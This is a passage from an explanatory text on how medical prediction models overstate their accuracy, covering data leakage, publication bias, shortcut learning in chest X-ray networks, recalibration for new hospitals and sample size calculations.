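Suppose researchers try 20 models on the test set of 100 patients with ten events, and every model has a true AUC of 0.75. If the errors in the 20 measured AUCs were independent, the highest would average about 0.92, which is 1.87 standard errors too high. In practice the errors are correlated, because all the models are tested on the same patients. A correlation of ρ multiplies the excess by √(1 − ρ), so with ρ = 0.8 the best model would average 0.83, still 0.08 too high. The calculation is rough because it assumes normally distributed errors.

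A lucky split between training and test data can also inflate a study's reported performance. An, Park and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Radiomics machine learning study with a small sample size*. Radiomics turns scans into hundreds of numerical measurements of shape and texture, which they used to try to distinguish low-grade from high-grade meningiomas, a kind of brain tumour, in 258 patients. They split the patients 70:30 at random 1,000 times, each time tuning a lasso model on the larger part by cross-validation and testing it on the smaller part.

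In the study by An and colleagues, the average test AUC across random splits was 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.045. In one split the cross-validated AUC was 0.88 and the test AUC was 0.67. In another they were 0.71 and 0.91, although only the random assignment of patients differed. A team that tried ten splits and reported the best test result would get about 0.87 on average. With half the patients, the average test AUC fell to 0.70 and the standard deviation rose to 0.073. The best of ten splits would then average 0.81, about the same as the average for the full dataset.

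### Data leakage

Data leakage is the use of information from the test patients while building a model. Unlike test noise, it biases results upwards.

*The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, gives the best-known example. A simulated dataset has 50 people in two equal groups and 5,000 predictors, all random numbers, so the true error rate of any classifier is 50%. An analyst uses all 50 people to find the 100 predictors most strongly correlated with group membership. The analyst then cross-validates a nearest-neighbour classifier on those predictors, and its error rate averages 3%.

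Cross-validation overstates performance when the predictors were chosen using everyone in the dataset, including the people later held out. Suppose a study has 25 people in each of two groups and 5,000 predictors, none of which is related to group membership. The chance difference between the groups in one predictor has a standard error of 0.28σ, where σ is the predictor's standard deviation. The 100 largest differences average about 2.7 standard errors, or 0.75σ. If the analyst selects those 100 predictors and then cross-validates a model, the held-out people show these differences too, because their data helped determine the selection. Together, the 100 differences separate the groups almost perfectly, but they disappear in new people. A fair test would hold out some people first and choose the 100 predictors afresh from the others in every round of cross-validation.

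The bias is smaller with more people and fewer predictors but remains large. Stanford University's lecture notes *K-fold cross-validation* describe a dataset of 200 people and 1,000 gene measurements, where an analyst uses all the data to select the best 20 genes. If every gene were noise and the two groups were equal in size, a rough calculation gives a cross-validated accuracy of about 75%, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

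Tuning on the test patients also leaks information, but the harm depends on how many settings the researchers try. Vabalas and colleagues compared this kind of tuning with selecting predictors on all the data. They generated 50 random predictors for 20 to 1,000 simulated people, reduced them to a smaller set, and trained a support vector machine or logistic regression. Because the predictors were random, a fair test should have given 50% accuracy.

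When Vabalas and colleagues selected predictors and tuned models on everyone's data before cross-validating, accuracy was far above the chance level of 50% in small samples and still above it with 1,000 people. Holding out a test set from the start gave about 50% at every sample size. Selecting predictors on everyone's data was enough to make accuracy significantly too high at every sample size. Tuning alone did so at 56% of sample sizes for the support vector machine and at just one for logistic regression. The support vector machine had more settings to tune, and trying more of them increased its bias. Vabalas and colleagues caution that tuning could matter more in models that rely less on selecting predictors.

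They also ran a version with a real signal, in which ten of the 50 predictors differed between the groups by half a standard deviation. In fair tests, accuracy rose with sample size to about 77% at 700 people, close to the 79% a perfect model could reach. The leaky cross-validation often gave 100% accuracy with fewer than 60 people, and the overestimate shrank as the sample grew. Leakage alone can therefore make small studies look better than large ones, even though models trained on more people are more accurate.

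Leakage can also occur when patients contribute several images. If researchers assign images to the training and test sets at random, most patients will have images in both. Two slices of one brain share the same anatomy, scanner and diagnosis, so a network can score well by recognising the person. This error produced the nearly perfect scores in Rahman's experiment on 40 people. Researchers need to assign all of a patient's images to the same set.

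Resampling before splitting has a similar effect. In the running example, oversampling makes each of the 30 patients with the event appear about nine times. If the researchers then divide the 540 records into five groups at random, almost every event in a test group has an identical copy in the training data. A fully grown tree or a nearest-neighbour classifier can classify the event correctly by matching it to that copy. Logistic regression can't memorise individual patients as easily, so the error also favours flexible methods in a comparison. SMOTE creates synthetic patients between two real ones, so a training record may be partly based on a patient in the test group, though it is a less exact copy.

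*Why Radiomics Rarely Reaches the Clinic* (Pozzi, D'Argenzio and colleagues, 2026) collects measurements of two errors that inflate the AUC in radiomics. Selecting predictors before cross-validation raised the AUC by up to 0.15 across ten public datasets. Oversampling before cross-validation raised it by up to 0.34 and produced AUCs as high as 0.90 for random outcomes.

### How common leakage is

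Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% of studies applying SMOTE resample the whole dataset before splitting it (95% confidence interval 26% to 48%). The estimate covers all fields, the largest being medicine. Of the 110 papers reviewed, 46 made this error and 41 resampled only the training data, while the order was unstated in 23. The share with the error had not clearly fallen since 2020. They also describe a 2021 reanalysis of models for preterm birth, which found more than 20 studies with nearly perfect results that fell sharply once the data were split before oversampling.

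Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, gathered reviews that found leakage in 294 papers from 17 fields. They define leakage more broadly than we do here. Their eight types include predictors that would not be available in practice, such as blood pressure drugs in a model that predicts high blood pressure, and test patients who do not represent the population of interest. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers from 30 fields by May 2024.

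The rates behind these totals vary widely between reviews. One review found problems in 39 of 50 radiology papers, and another found them in 18 of 122 neuroimaging papers. The true number of affected papers is probably much higher than 648. Kapoor and Narayanan note that most reviewers read only the papers and not the code, which may contain more errors. The essay *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* adds that most of the affected fields are medical, perhaps because medical researchers check one another's work more often.

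Correcting leakage can change which model looks best. Kapoor and Narayanan reanalysed studies of civil war prediction in which complex models had seemed far better than logistic regression. After they corrected the leakage, the complex models had no substantial advantage.

### Results that nobody publishes

Selective publication raises the accuracies reported across a field, even if every team tests its model fairly. Suppose many teams try to detect depression from scans, the true accuracy is always 61%, and they publish only if they measure at least 70%. If each team tests its model on 20 people, about 28% of the teams would publish, and their average accuracy would be 74%. With 200 people, fewer than 1% would reach the threshold. Teams are also more likely to publish a disappointing result from a large study, because they have spent years on it. Small studies would then report higher accuracies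 than large ones, although the 74% in this example is still well below the 90% reported in some schizophrenia studies.

Negative results are scarce. Pozzi and colleagues cite a survey in which one of 149 radiomics articles reported a negative result, and a review in which 26 of 27 studies of glioma, another brain tumour, were positive. We can't tell from either figure how many negative studies went unpublished, because some of the positive results may be correct and others may come from leakage.

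The effect of publication bias may be small in some fields. In *Comparative diagnostic accuracy of radiomics, deep learning, and hybrid AI* (2026), Dong, Li and colleagues reviewed 22 studies of lung nodules. They adjusted for missing studies using trim-and-fill, which estimates them from how lopsided the published results are, and the average AUCs changed by less than 0.01. They nevertheless suggest that publication bias inflated sensitivity by 3% to 5%. Trim-and-fill cannot correct errors within the published studies, such as leakage.

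### Whether small studies have more similar patients

Schnack and Kahn explain how the high accuracies could be real. A small study can recruit people of similar age, from one area and at the same stage of illness, so the disease may affect their brains in similar ways. A large study has to accept more varied patients, and no single pattern fits them all.

The effect size d is the distance between the average model scores of patients and healthy people, divided by the standard deviation within each group. If the scores are normally distributed, accuracy is Φ(d/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so an accuracy of 90% corresponds to a d of 2.56. If two kinds of patient share a fraction f of the brain differences that the model uses, training on one kind and testing on the other multiplies d by f. Training and testing on a mixture multiplies it by √((1 + f)/2). With f = 0.5,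 accuracy falls from 90% to 74% in the first case and to 87% in the second.

The model can reproduce the decline in the schizophrenia studies, but Schnack and Kahn chose its parameters to follow the published results rather than fitting them formally. They assumed that patients in samples of up to 50 people were alike and that different kinds of patient had no brain differences in common. Their other evidence is mixed. In the one large study with a separate test sample, accuracy fell by only one percentage point. It fell by more than ten points in two smaller studies and rose in two others. Test noise could also explain these differences.

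Flint and colleagues argue that this is not the main explanation. They drew their small samples at random from one large group, so the people in them were no more alike than those in the large samples, and accuracies of up to 95% still occurred. The accuracy of the dummy classifier, which used no information about the patients, varied in the same way. Small studies can therefore produce very high accuracies without similar patients, but because the sampling was random, the experiment could not test whether similar patients also have an effect. Schnack and Kahn themselves accept that poor results from small samples may go unpublished.

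Testing the model on new, similar patients from the same hospital could distinguish between these explanations. Accuracy should stay about the same if the original patients were unusually alike, but fall if noise, selection or leakage inflated it. Without such a test, 90% accuracy in a small study is weak evidence that the model works for any group of patients.

### Nested cross-validation and bootstrap correction

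Nested cross-validation prevents the leakage caused by selecting predictors and tuning. In the running example, it works as follows:

1. Divide the 300 patients into five groups of 60, each with six events.
2. Set one group aside. Use only the other 240 patients, with 24 events, for everything that follows, including filling in missing values, any resampling and selecting predictors.
3. Divide those 240 into five smaller groups and use ordinary cross-validation among them to choose the settings, repeating the selection of predictors each time.
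4. Build a model with the chosen settings on all 240 patients, and test it once on the 60 set aside.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the other four groups and average the five results.
6. Run the same procedure on all 300 patients to get the final model.

The five test models may use different predictors and settings, so their average performance estimates how well the whole procedure works rather than any one model. With 20 candidate settings, the five rounds require 505 model fits, which takes very little computing time for logistic regression but a lot for a large network. In Vabalas and colleagues' simulations, nested cross-validation gave about 50% accuracy on pure noise at all sample sizes.

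Bootstrap correction estimates optimism as the average gap between a refitted model's AUC on its own resample and its AUC on the original 300 patients. Each resample contains about 190 different people, many of them more than once. If researchers tune by cross-validation within a resample, they must keep all copies of a patient in the same fold, or they will test the model on patients it was trained on.

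The bootstrap correction is too small for models that memorise. If all the predictors are noise, a nearest-neighbour classifier that copies the outcome of the most similar patient has an AUC of 1 on the resample and about 0.82 on the original 300 patients, because the resample contains 63% of them. The difference of 0.18 is the estimated optimism. Subtracting it from the apparent AUC of 1 gives a corrected AUC of 0.82 for a model that does no better than chance. Testing each model only on the patients missing from its resample, known as the out-of-bag bootstrap, gives the correct 0.5. For models that learn something, the out-of-bag estimate is slightly too low because each resample contains fewer distinct patients than the full dataset.

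An and colleagues compared the out-of-bag bootstrap with ordinary and nested cross-validation on the ten splits of the meningioma data where the test AUC fell furthest below the cross-validated one. The median test AUC was 0.68, while ordinary cross-validation had estimated 0.86, nested cross-validation 0.84 and the bootstrap 0.81. They conclude that no method closes such a gap, but they had picked these splits for their poor test results, which were partly bad luck. The average test AUC over all 1,000 splits was 0.80, very close to the bootstrap estimate.

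Neither method adds events, so the estimate remains imprecise. In the running example, the standard error is about 0.05, so even an unbiased estimate of 0.75 is compatible with a true AUC from 0.65 to 0.85. Researchers who run nested cross-validation on 20 procedures and report only the best one reintroduce selection bias. The methods also cannot replace external validation, and they cannot detect a predictor that would be unavailable in practice or two records that belong to the same patient under different numbers.

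## Why models lose accuracy in other hospitals and later years

Internal validation estimates how well a model performs only on new patients like those in the development data. At another hospital, or at the same hospital five years later, the mix of patients, the event rate, the way staff measure predictors and the available treatments can all differ, so performance can drop even if the model never overfitted.

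The effect depends on what has changed. In the earlier example, model A correctly predicted risks of 2%, 7% and 21% for three groups of 100 patients. The table shows the effect of moving it to a hospital that differs in one respect.

| Difference at the new hospital | AUC | Calibration intercept | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0 | 1 |
| More patients in the middle group (50, 200 and 50 instead of 100 each) | 0.67 | 0 | 1 |
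| The disease is twice as common but has the same signs | 0.73 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Imprecise measurements put a third of patients in a random group | 0.66 | 0 | 0.6 |
| A device reads too high, which doubles everyone's predicted odds | 0.73 | −0.69 | 1 |
| Better treatment halves everyone's true odds | 0.73 | −0.69 | 1 |

### The mix of patients and the event rate

With more patients in the middle group, risks are more alike and patients are harder to rank, so the AUC falls to 0.67 even though every predicted risk is still correct. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of 104 cardiovascular models on patients from clinical trials, who tend to be more alike than patients in ordinary practice. The median AUC was 0.76 in the development data and 0.64 in the trials. Adjusting for the mix of patients raised the trial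 AUC to 0.68, so the mix explained about a third of the drop.

van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, explains when to expect a change in AUC and when to expect a change in calibration. In prognosis, predictors such as age and cholesterol usually help to cause the outcome. Another hospital may have older patients, but two people with the same values should have the same risk in both places. A well-calibrated model therefore stays well calibrated, while its AUC changes.

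In diagnosis, the disease usually causes the predictors, such as fever or chest pain. Where the disease is more common, the people who have it still have the same symptoms, so the AUC stays the same. But everyone's true odds of having the disease are higher, just as rebalancing the training data changes everyone's predicted odds. If the prevalence doubles from 10% to 20%, the true odds rise by a factor of 2.25, and the model's predicted risks are too low.

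van Amsterdam tested the theory on 1,170 external validations of 342 cardiovascular models. The variance of the relative change in AUC was about eight times larger for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones, as the theory predicts. Only 16 of the validations were of diagnostic models, however, and the data did not include calibration. Many real models also mix causes and consequences of the disease.

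Overfitted models may not stay calibrated in other hospitals. Model C predicted the right total number of events in its own hospital only because its errors cancelled out. At a hospital with 150 low-risk patients, 150 middle-risk patients and no high-risk patients, it would predict about five events, but 13 or 14 would occur.

### Measurement and treatment

Random measurement error makes patients with and without the event look more alike, which lowers the AUC. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues show in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings* (2019) that a constant shift, such as a blood glucose monitor that reads too high for everyone, leaves the AUC unchanged. The shift still makes the predicted risks wrong. In the table, random error also lowers the calibration slope to 0.6. A low slope is the usual sign of overfitting, but less precise measurements at a new hospital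 can also cause one.

People also record predictors differently. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of ovarian tumours in which the share of patients recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from about 0% to 20%, depending on the clinician. Some clinicians asked about it more thoroughly than others, and clinicians disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy.

Changes in treatment can make a model less accurate over time, as happened with EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. Researchers checked it on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, 4.1% of patients died and the model predicted 5.6%. By the end, 2.8% died and it predicted 7.6%. Patients had become older, which raised their predicted risks, while surgery and anaesthesia had improved. The AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, so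 a hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed the growing overestimate. A successful model can also come to overestimate risk if doctors use it to find and treat high-risk patients, because fewer of those patients will then have the event.

### Shortcut learning

A network can also predict a disease from something that accompanies it in the development data but isn't part of it, such as a mark left by a particular scanner. Researchers call this shortcut learning. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied it in 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

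"Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs" (Zech et al., 2018) describes a convolutional network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Its AUC was 0.931 in new patients from those two hospitals combined and 0.815 in patients from Indiana. A rule that ignored the image and scored each patient by their hospital's average pneumonia rate reached 0.861 on the combined test. Within each hospital, the network's AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. A second network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two. One clue was a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image.

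Zech and colleagues then changed the pneumonia rates by selecting patients. With a rate of 5% at both Mount Sinai and the NIH, the AUC was 0.739 in new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it rose to 0.899 in new patients from the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because they rest on 39 cases, but the gain at the first two hospitals clearly did not carry over.

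Zech and colleagues distinguish learning a shortcut from ordinary overfitting. They stopped training early and tested only on patients the network had not seen. A shortcut is a real pattern that recurs in new patients from the same hospital, so internal validation cannot detect it.

A model can learn a shortcut even when all its data comes from one hospital. At Mount Sinai, the wards and the emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network distinguished their X-rays with 100% accuracy. Pneumonia was present in 41.1% of the ward X-rays and 32.8% of the emergency ones, so a model could use the department as a clue to the diagnosis. The researchers noticed the difference between the scanners only after looking through the images.

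With enough data, researchers can compare patients scanned in the same way. Van Calster and colleagues describe a network for hip fractures with an AUC of 0.78. Among patients matched on age, sex, weight, falls and pain, the AUC fell to 0.67. When patients were also matched on the scanner and other hospital procedures, it fell to 0.52, barely better than chance. A hospital with 30 events cannot make this comparison reliably. If ten of the events came from one scanner, the AUC for that scanner alone would have a standard error of about 0.09. A hospital with only one scanner cannot compare results between scanners.

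Newer networks still have related problems. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a convolutional network on the NIH X-rays and tested it at Stanford and in Hanoi. On the findings that the NIH data shared with each site, its average AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford and rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi, probably because the labels there were more accurate. The thresholds chosen on NIH data transferred much less well. The network found 42.4% of cases of fluid in the lungs at the NIH but 0.8% at Stanford, although its AUC for that finding was still above 0.82. Heat maps of the image regions behind each prediction hardly helped to identify wrong predictions.

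*RoentMod* (2025) describes a way to reduce shortcuts by adding artificial signs of disease to real X-rays and training a network on the edited images. The method removed most of the shortcuts tested, but the network then tended to miss one finding when another was present. On X-rays from other hospitals, networks trained on much larger datasets still did better.

### Models for covid-19

During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers quickly built many imaging models from whatever data were available. According to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, a systematic review one year into the pandemic found a lack of models fit for clinical use, and shortcut learning was a major reason. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that networks were highly accurate on X-rays from the sources they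 were trained on but performed poorly on X-rays from other sources.

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that networks did well on internal tests and badly on outside data even when all their training images came from a single region. The practice of combining images of covid-19 from one place with images of other patients from another therefore could not fully explain the loss of accuracy, and collecting images from similar hospitals was not enough to prevent it.

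The accuracy of models that used no images also varied between hospitals. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that predicts death in hospital from covid-19, which researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. On average, there were 65 deaths for every 100 predicted, and the calibration slope was 0.50. A new group of patients could plausibly have anywhere from 23 to 189 deaths per 100 predicted. Overfitting could explain the low slope, but not such large differences between places.

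### Schizophrenia trials

Models can fail in new settings because of both overfitting and real differences between patients. In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024) used data from five trials of antipsychotic drugs, with 1,513 patients in total. They applied penalised regression to 217 predictors to predict which patients would be in remission after four weeks. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Random guessing would score 50%.

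| Test | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| On the development data | 72% |
| Cross-validation within the same trial | 60% |
| On each of the other trials | 54% |
| Developed on four trials, tested on the fifth | 54% |

Two thirds of the drop in accuracy from 72% to 54% occurred within the same trial, where only overfitting can explain it. The smallest trial had 24 remissions, or 0.11 per candidate predictor. The rest of the drop occurred when the models were applied to other trials.

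Chekroud and colleagues offer three explanations for the failure. The patients were at different stages of the illness, the data lacked information such as social circumstances, and outcomes may depend on how each trial was run. A model cannot learn the effect of trial procedures from a single trial, because they are the same for everyone in it. Remission rates ranged from 24% to 47% across the trials, which can lower balanced accuracy if the threshold stays the same. This variation is unlikely to be the main cause, since the researchers found the same pattern when they predicted the percentage change in symptoms instead.

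Later work suggests that the number of predictors mattered. *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning* (2025) found that a model trained on 384 patients with 33 informative predictors worked in new patients. Models that also included many uninformative predictors failed even with 1,414 patients. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* (2025) reported models developed on 594 people with established schizophrenia and 323 with a first episode of psychosis. Each group's model for remission had a balanced accuracy of about 64% to 66% in the other group. These results show that prediction across different groups of patients is possible, but they are not directly comparable with the four-week results because the models predicted outcomes at three months.

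### Recalibration step by step

When a model ranks new patients well but predicts the wrong risks for them, a hospital can recalibrate it with a sample of local patients whose outcomes are known. Let LP again be the logit of the model's predicted risk.

1. Calculate LP for every local patient.
2. Update the intercept. Find the number a for which the risks from logit(risk) = a + LP add up to the number of events that occurred. If better treatment has halved everyone's odds, a is −0.69, and a predicted risk of 21% becomes 12%.
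3. If the risks are also too extreme or too close together, fit logit(risk) = a′ + b × LP instead. For model C, a′ is −0.83 and b is 0.5, which turn its risks of 0.2%, 3% and 27% into the correct 2%, 7% and 21%.
4. Test the result on local patients who were not used in steps 2 and 3, or use cross-validation.

Often only the model's intercept needs to change. *Validation of prediction models* covers 14,857 patients with heart failure at 90 hospitals in Ontario. For patients with the same characteristics, the risk of dying within a year ranged from about 17% to 29% across hospitals, while the effects of the predictors hardly varied.

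In *External validation of machine learning models for predicting prehospital delay*, Zeng, Yusufujiang and colleagues (2026) tested the combination of intercept and slope. They developed models on 1,377 stroke patients at one hospital in Kashgar, China, to predict who had taken more than 4.5 hours to arrive, and tested them on 1,015 patients at another hospital. More than 80% of patients at each hospital had arrived late, so they used SMOTE to add artificial patients who had arrived on time. This made the predicted risks of delay too low, whereas oversampling a rare event usually makes its predicted risks too high.

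| Logistic regression at the second hospital | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with SMOTE | 0.756 | 0.180 |
| Trained with SMOTE, then recalibrated | 0.756 | 0.123 |
| Trained without SMOTE | 0.774 | 0.122 |

Giving every patient the average risk would have scored 0.140, better than the model trained with SMOTE. Recalibrating the SMOTE model corrected this but made it no better than a model trained without SMOTE, which needed no local data. Performance fell little at the second hospital. The AUC for boosted trees was 0.776 in cross-validation at the first hospital and 0.771 at the second, though both hospitals are in the same prefecture.

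### How many local patients recalibration needs

The local sample must be large enough to estimate one or two numbers precisely. The table gives approximate 95% ranges for a hospital with the running example's three risk groups and a model that is already correct.

| Local patients | Events | Error in the odds after updating the intercept | Estimated slope (true value 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | up to a factor of 2.0 | 0.2 to 1.8 |
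| 300 | 30 | up to a factor of 1.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 100 | up to a factor of 1.2 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| 2,000 | 200 | up to a factor of 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 |

Recalibrating on 100 patients can easily make a good model worse. This happened to models developed on 500 patients in a simulation in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (Ebrahim, 2026). With 300 patients, a hospital could correct a large error in the average risk but should probably not adjust the slope. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that external validation needs at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller outcome group, which means at least 1,000 to 2,000 patients in total if the event rate is 10%.

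*Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that re-estimating every coefficient never did better than recalibration and often needed substantially more data to do as well.

### What recalibration cannot repair

Recalibration with a positive slope keeps patients in the same order of predicted risk, so it cannot raise the AUC. It also cannot remove a shortcut or correct one predictor's effect relative to the others.

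*External validation of models for predicting cumulative live birth* illustrates the last point with a model for couples having fertility treatment. Recalibrating the intercept and slope shrank every coefficient to about three quarters of its original size. When the researchers re-estimated the coefficients separately, the one for type of treatment fell from 0.216 to nearly zero (−0.006), and the one for male infertility changed sign, from −0.101 to 0.051. Recalibration could not have made both changes, because it multiplies every coefficient by the same number.

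Recalibration can also correct for the wrong thing. In the first table, a device that reads too high and a better treatment both give an intercept of −0.69. Recalibration corrects the predicted risks in either case, but if the device is the cause, they will be wrong again once someone repairs it. *Against reflexive recalibration* (Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues that researchers should look for the cause first. One of its examples is a model for prostate cancer. Research studies recorded any family history of the disease, while ordinary clinics usually noted only striking cases, so a recorded family history meant a higher risk in the clinics than in the studies.

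Van Calster and colleagues recommend that a hospital run a local validation study before using a model. Swaminathan and colleagues object that about 5,000 American hospitals have an intensive care unit, many with fewer than five beds, and that these hospitals cannot each run such a study. When the reason a model fails is known, as in the prostate example, other hospitals can judge without collecting new data whether they will have the same problem.

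## Calculating how many patients a model needs

Researchers can avoid much overfitting by calculating, before they build a model, how many patients it needs. This number depends on the number of candidate parameters, the event rate and how well the predictors can predict the event. Many researchers have instead used ten events per variable for every problem.

### The rule of ten events per variable

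The rule of ten events per variable (EPV) goes back to a 1996 simulation study by Peduzzi and colleagues, who found no major problem with logistic regression when the EPV was above 10. A 2007 simulation study found severe problems mainly at an EPV of 2 to 4 and concluded that the rule was too cautious, but one from 2011 found substantial problems even at an EPV above 10.

To find out why, van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues (2016) simulated 465 scenarios with 10,000 datasets each in *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion*. Part of the reason was that the earlier studies had simulated different problems. The error in the coefficients depended on the strength and number of the predictors as well as on the EPV. It also shrank when they added patients without the event, which leaves the EPV unchanged.

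In small datasets, the predictors sometimes separate patients with and without the event perfectly, and the coefficients then grow without limit. Researchers usually drop such datasets from a simulation, but they detect them in different ways. In one scenario with four events per variable and a true coefficient of 1.39, the average error was 0.57 with one detection method and 0.19 with another. Van Smeden and colleagues concluded that the evidence for the events-per-variable rule is weak.

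A more basic objection is that the simulations behind the rule tested whether regression estimates its coefficients accurately, whereas a prediction model needs to estimate risks accurately. Jinks, Royston and Parmar (2015) note in *Discrimination-based sample size calculations for multivariable prognostic models for time-to-event data* that the accuracy of coefficients is not the main concern when the aim is to predict an outcome.

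In *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models*, Pavlou, Omar and Ambler (2025) calculated how many patients a logistic regression with 20 predictors needs for an average calibration slope of 0.9, and checked the answers by simulation. The following table converts their results into events per variable.

| Event rate | True AUC 0.70 | True AUC 0.75 | True AUC 0.80 |
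|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21 | 14 | 10 |
| 30% | 30 | 20 | 15 |
| 50% | 43 | 30 | 23 |

Ten events per variable (EPV) is enough in only one of the nine cases. Weak predictors need more events because their real effects are harder to tell from chance differences. As in the 2014 simulation, the EPV also has to be higher when the event is common.

Rare predictors are a separate problem. Ogundimu, Altman and Collins (2016) used the records of more than 2 million patients in general practice to study yes-or-no predictors that few patients have. They concluded, in *Adequate sample size for developing prediction models*, that an adequate sample size is not simply related to the EPV. Suppose 1% of patients have a genetic variant. A study with 2,000 patients, 200 events and 20 predictors satisfies the rule, but only 20 of its patients carry the variant, and perhaps two or three of them had the event.

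Researchers also misapply the rule. *Prehabilitative parenteral nutrition and surgery-related muscle loss*, a study of patients having major stomach or oesophageal surgery, based its sample size on ten patients per variable instead of ten events. Of its 115 patients, 18 had the event, so the model's six predictors had about three events each. The paper acknowledges the mistake and presents the model as exploratory.

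### Three criteria for a yes-or-no outcome

Riley and colleagues replaced the rule with formulas in 2019. *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model* (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, 2020) explains them to medical researchers. For an outcome that either happens or does not, the researcher calculates three sample sizes and uses the largest. The free program pmsampsize does the arithmetic.

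The inputs are the number of candidate parameters p, the event rate φ and the Cox-Snell R², which measures how much the predictors explain. It comes from the likelihood ratio statistic, LR, which is twice the gain in log-likelihood over a model that gives everyone the average risk:

R² = 1 − e^(−LR/n).

Unlike the R² of ordinary regression, this one cannot reach 1. Its maximum is

R²max = 1 − (φ^φ × (1 − φ)^(1−φ))²,

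or 0.478 at an event rate of 10%. If nobody knows how well the predictors will do, a cautious assumption is 15% of the maximum. In the running example that is 0.15 × 0.478 = 0.072, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.75.

**Little overfitting.** The expected shrinkage factor S should be at least 0.9. This factor is the number by which the coefficients would have to be multiplied to correct for overfitting, and it approximates the calibration slope in new patients. A predictor that is pure noise raises LR by about 1 on average, so with p parameters about p of the total comes from chance. The share that is real is

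S ≈ 1 − p/LR.

The development data also make the model look better than it is, with an apparent R² of about R²/S. Putting that into the definition of R² and solving for n gives

n = p / ((S − 1) × ln(1 − R²/S)).

With p = 20, S = 0.9 and R² = 0.072, n is about 2,410.

**Small optimism in explained variation.** The apparent R² and the true one, each divided by R²max, should differ by no more than 0.05. Since the apparent value is R²/S, the condition becomes

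S ≥ R² / (R² + 0.05 × R²max).

In the example this is 0.15/0.20 = 0.75. Using 0.75 instead of 0.9 in the formula for n gives about 800 patients.

**A precise overall risk.** The study should be able to estimate the event rate itself to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence:

n = (1.96/0.05)² × φ(1 − φ).

This comes to about 140 patients. A margin of five points is lenient for a rare event, because any estimate from 5% to 15% would satisfy it. A margin of two points would require about 860 patients.

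| Criterion | Patients needed | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage factor of at least 0.9 | 2,410 | 241 |
| Optimism in explained variation of at most 0.05 | 800 | 80 |
| Overall risk within 5 percentage points | 140 | 14 |

The hospital therefore needs 2,410 patients, about eight times as many as it has. Each parameter requires about 120 patients, so 300 patients are enough for only two. The researchers would have to choose those two using earlier studies or clinical knowledge, not the data.

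If they used all 20 anyway, LR would average about 43, of which 20 would be due to chance, and S would be about 0.54. The least-squares version of the example gave almost the same calibration slope.

The need to limit overfitting does not always determine the required sample size. *Nomogram for predicting postoperative recurrence in patients with microvascular invasion-negative hepatocellular carcinoma*, a liver cancer study, used five predictors, an AUC of 0.75 and an event rate of 60% in its calculation. The program gave a required sample of 369 patients with 222 events, or 44 events per predictor. This is the number of patients needed to estimate an overall risk of 60% to within five percentage points. With only five predictors, limiting overfitting requires fewer patients.

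### When the formula gives too few patients

The calculation is accurate only if the assumed strength of the predictors is accurate. In the running example, assuming 30% of the maximum R² instead of 15% would reduce the requirement from 2,410 patients to about 1,150, and assuming 7.5% would raise it to about 4,900. Researchers usually take this input from published models, and small studies tend to report inflated performance. If a hospital entered an inflated AUC of 0.85 when the true value was 0.75, the overfitting formula would give 1,040 patients instead of 2,310. Pavlou and colleagues advise researchers to choose a conservative value.

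The formula also gives too small a number when the predictors really are strong. It treats all patients as contributing about equally to the estimates. In logistic regression, a patient with risk π contributes in proportion to π(1 − π), which is largest at a risk of 50% and close to zero when the outcome is almost certain. When a model's AUC is high, many patients are in this second group. The formula's answer may need to rise by 20% for an AUC of 0.8, 50% for 0.85 and 100% for 0.9. With ten predictors, an event rate of 10% and an AUC of 0.9, the formula gives 360 patients, but models developed on that many patients had a median slope of 0.80.

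Pavlou and colleagues correct most of this by entering a lower AUC into the formula. Their program, samplesizedev, calculates the lower value, which in the same case is 0.834 instead of 0.90. The formula then gives 590 patients, and the median slope rises to 0.88.

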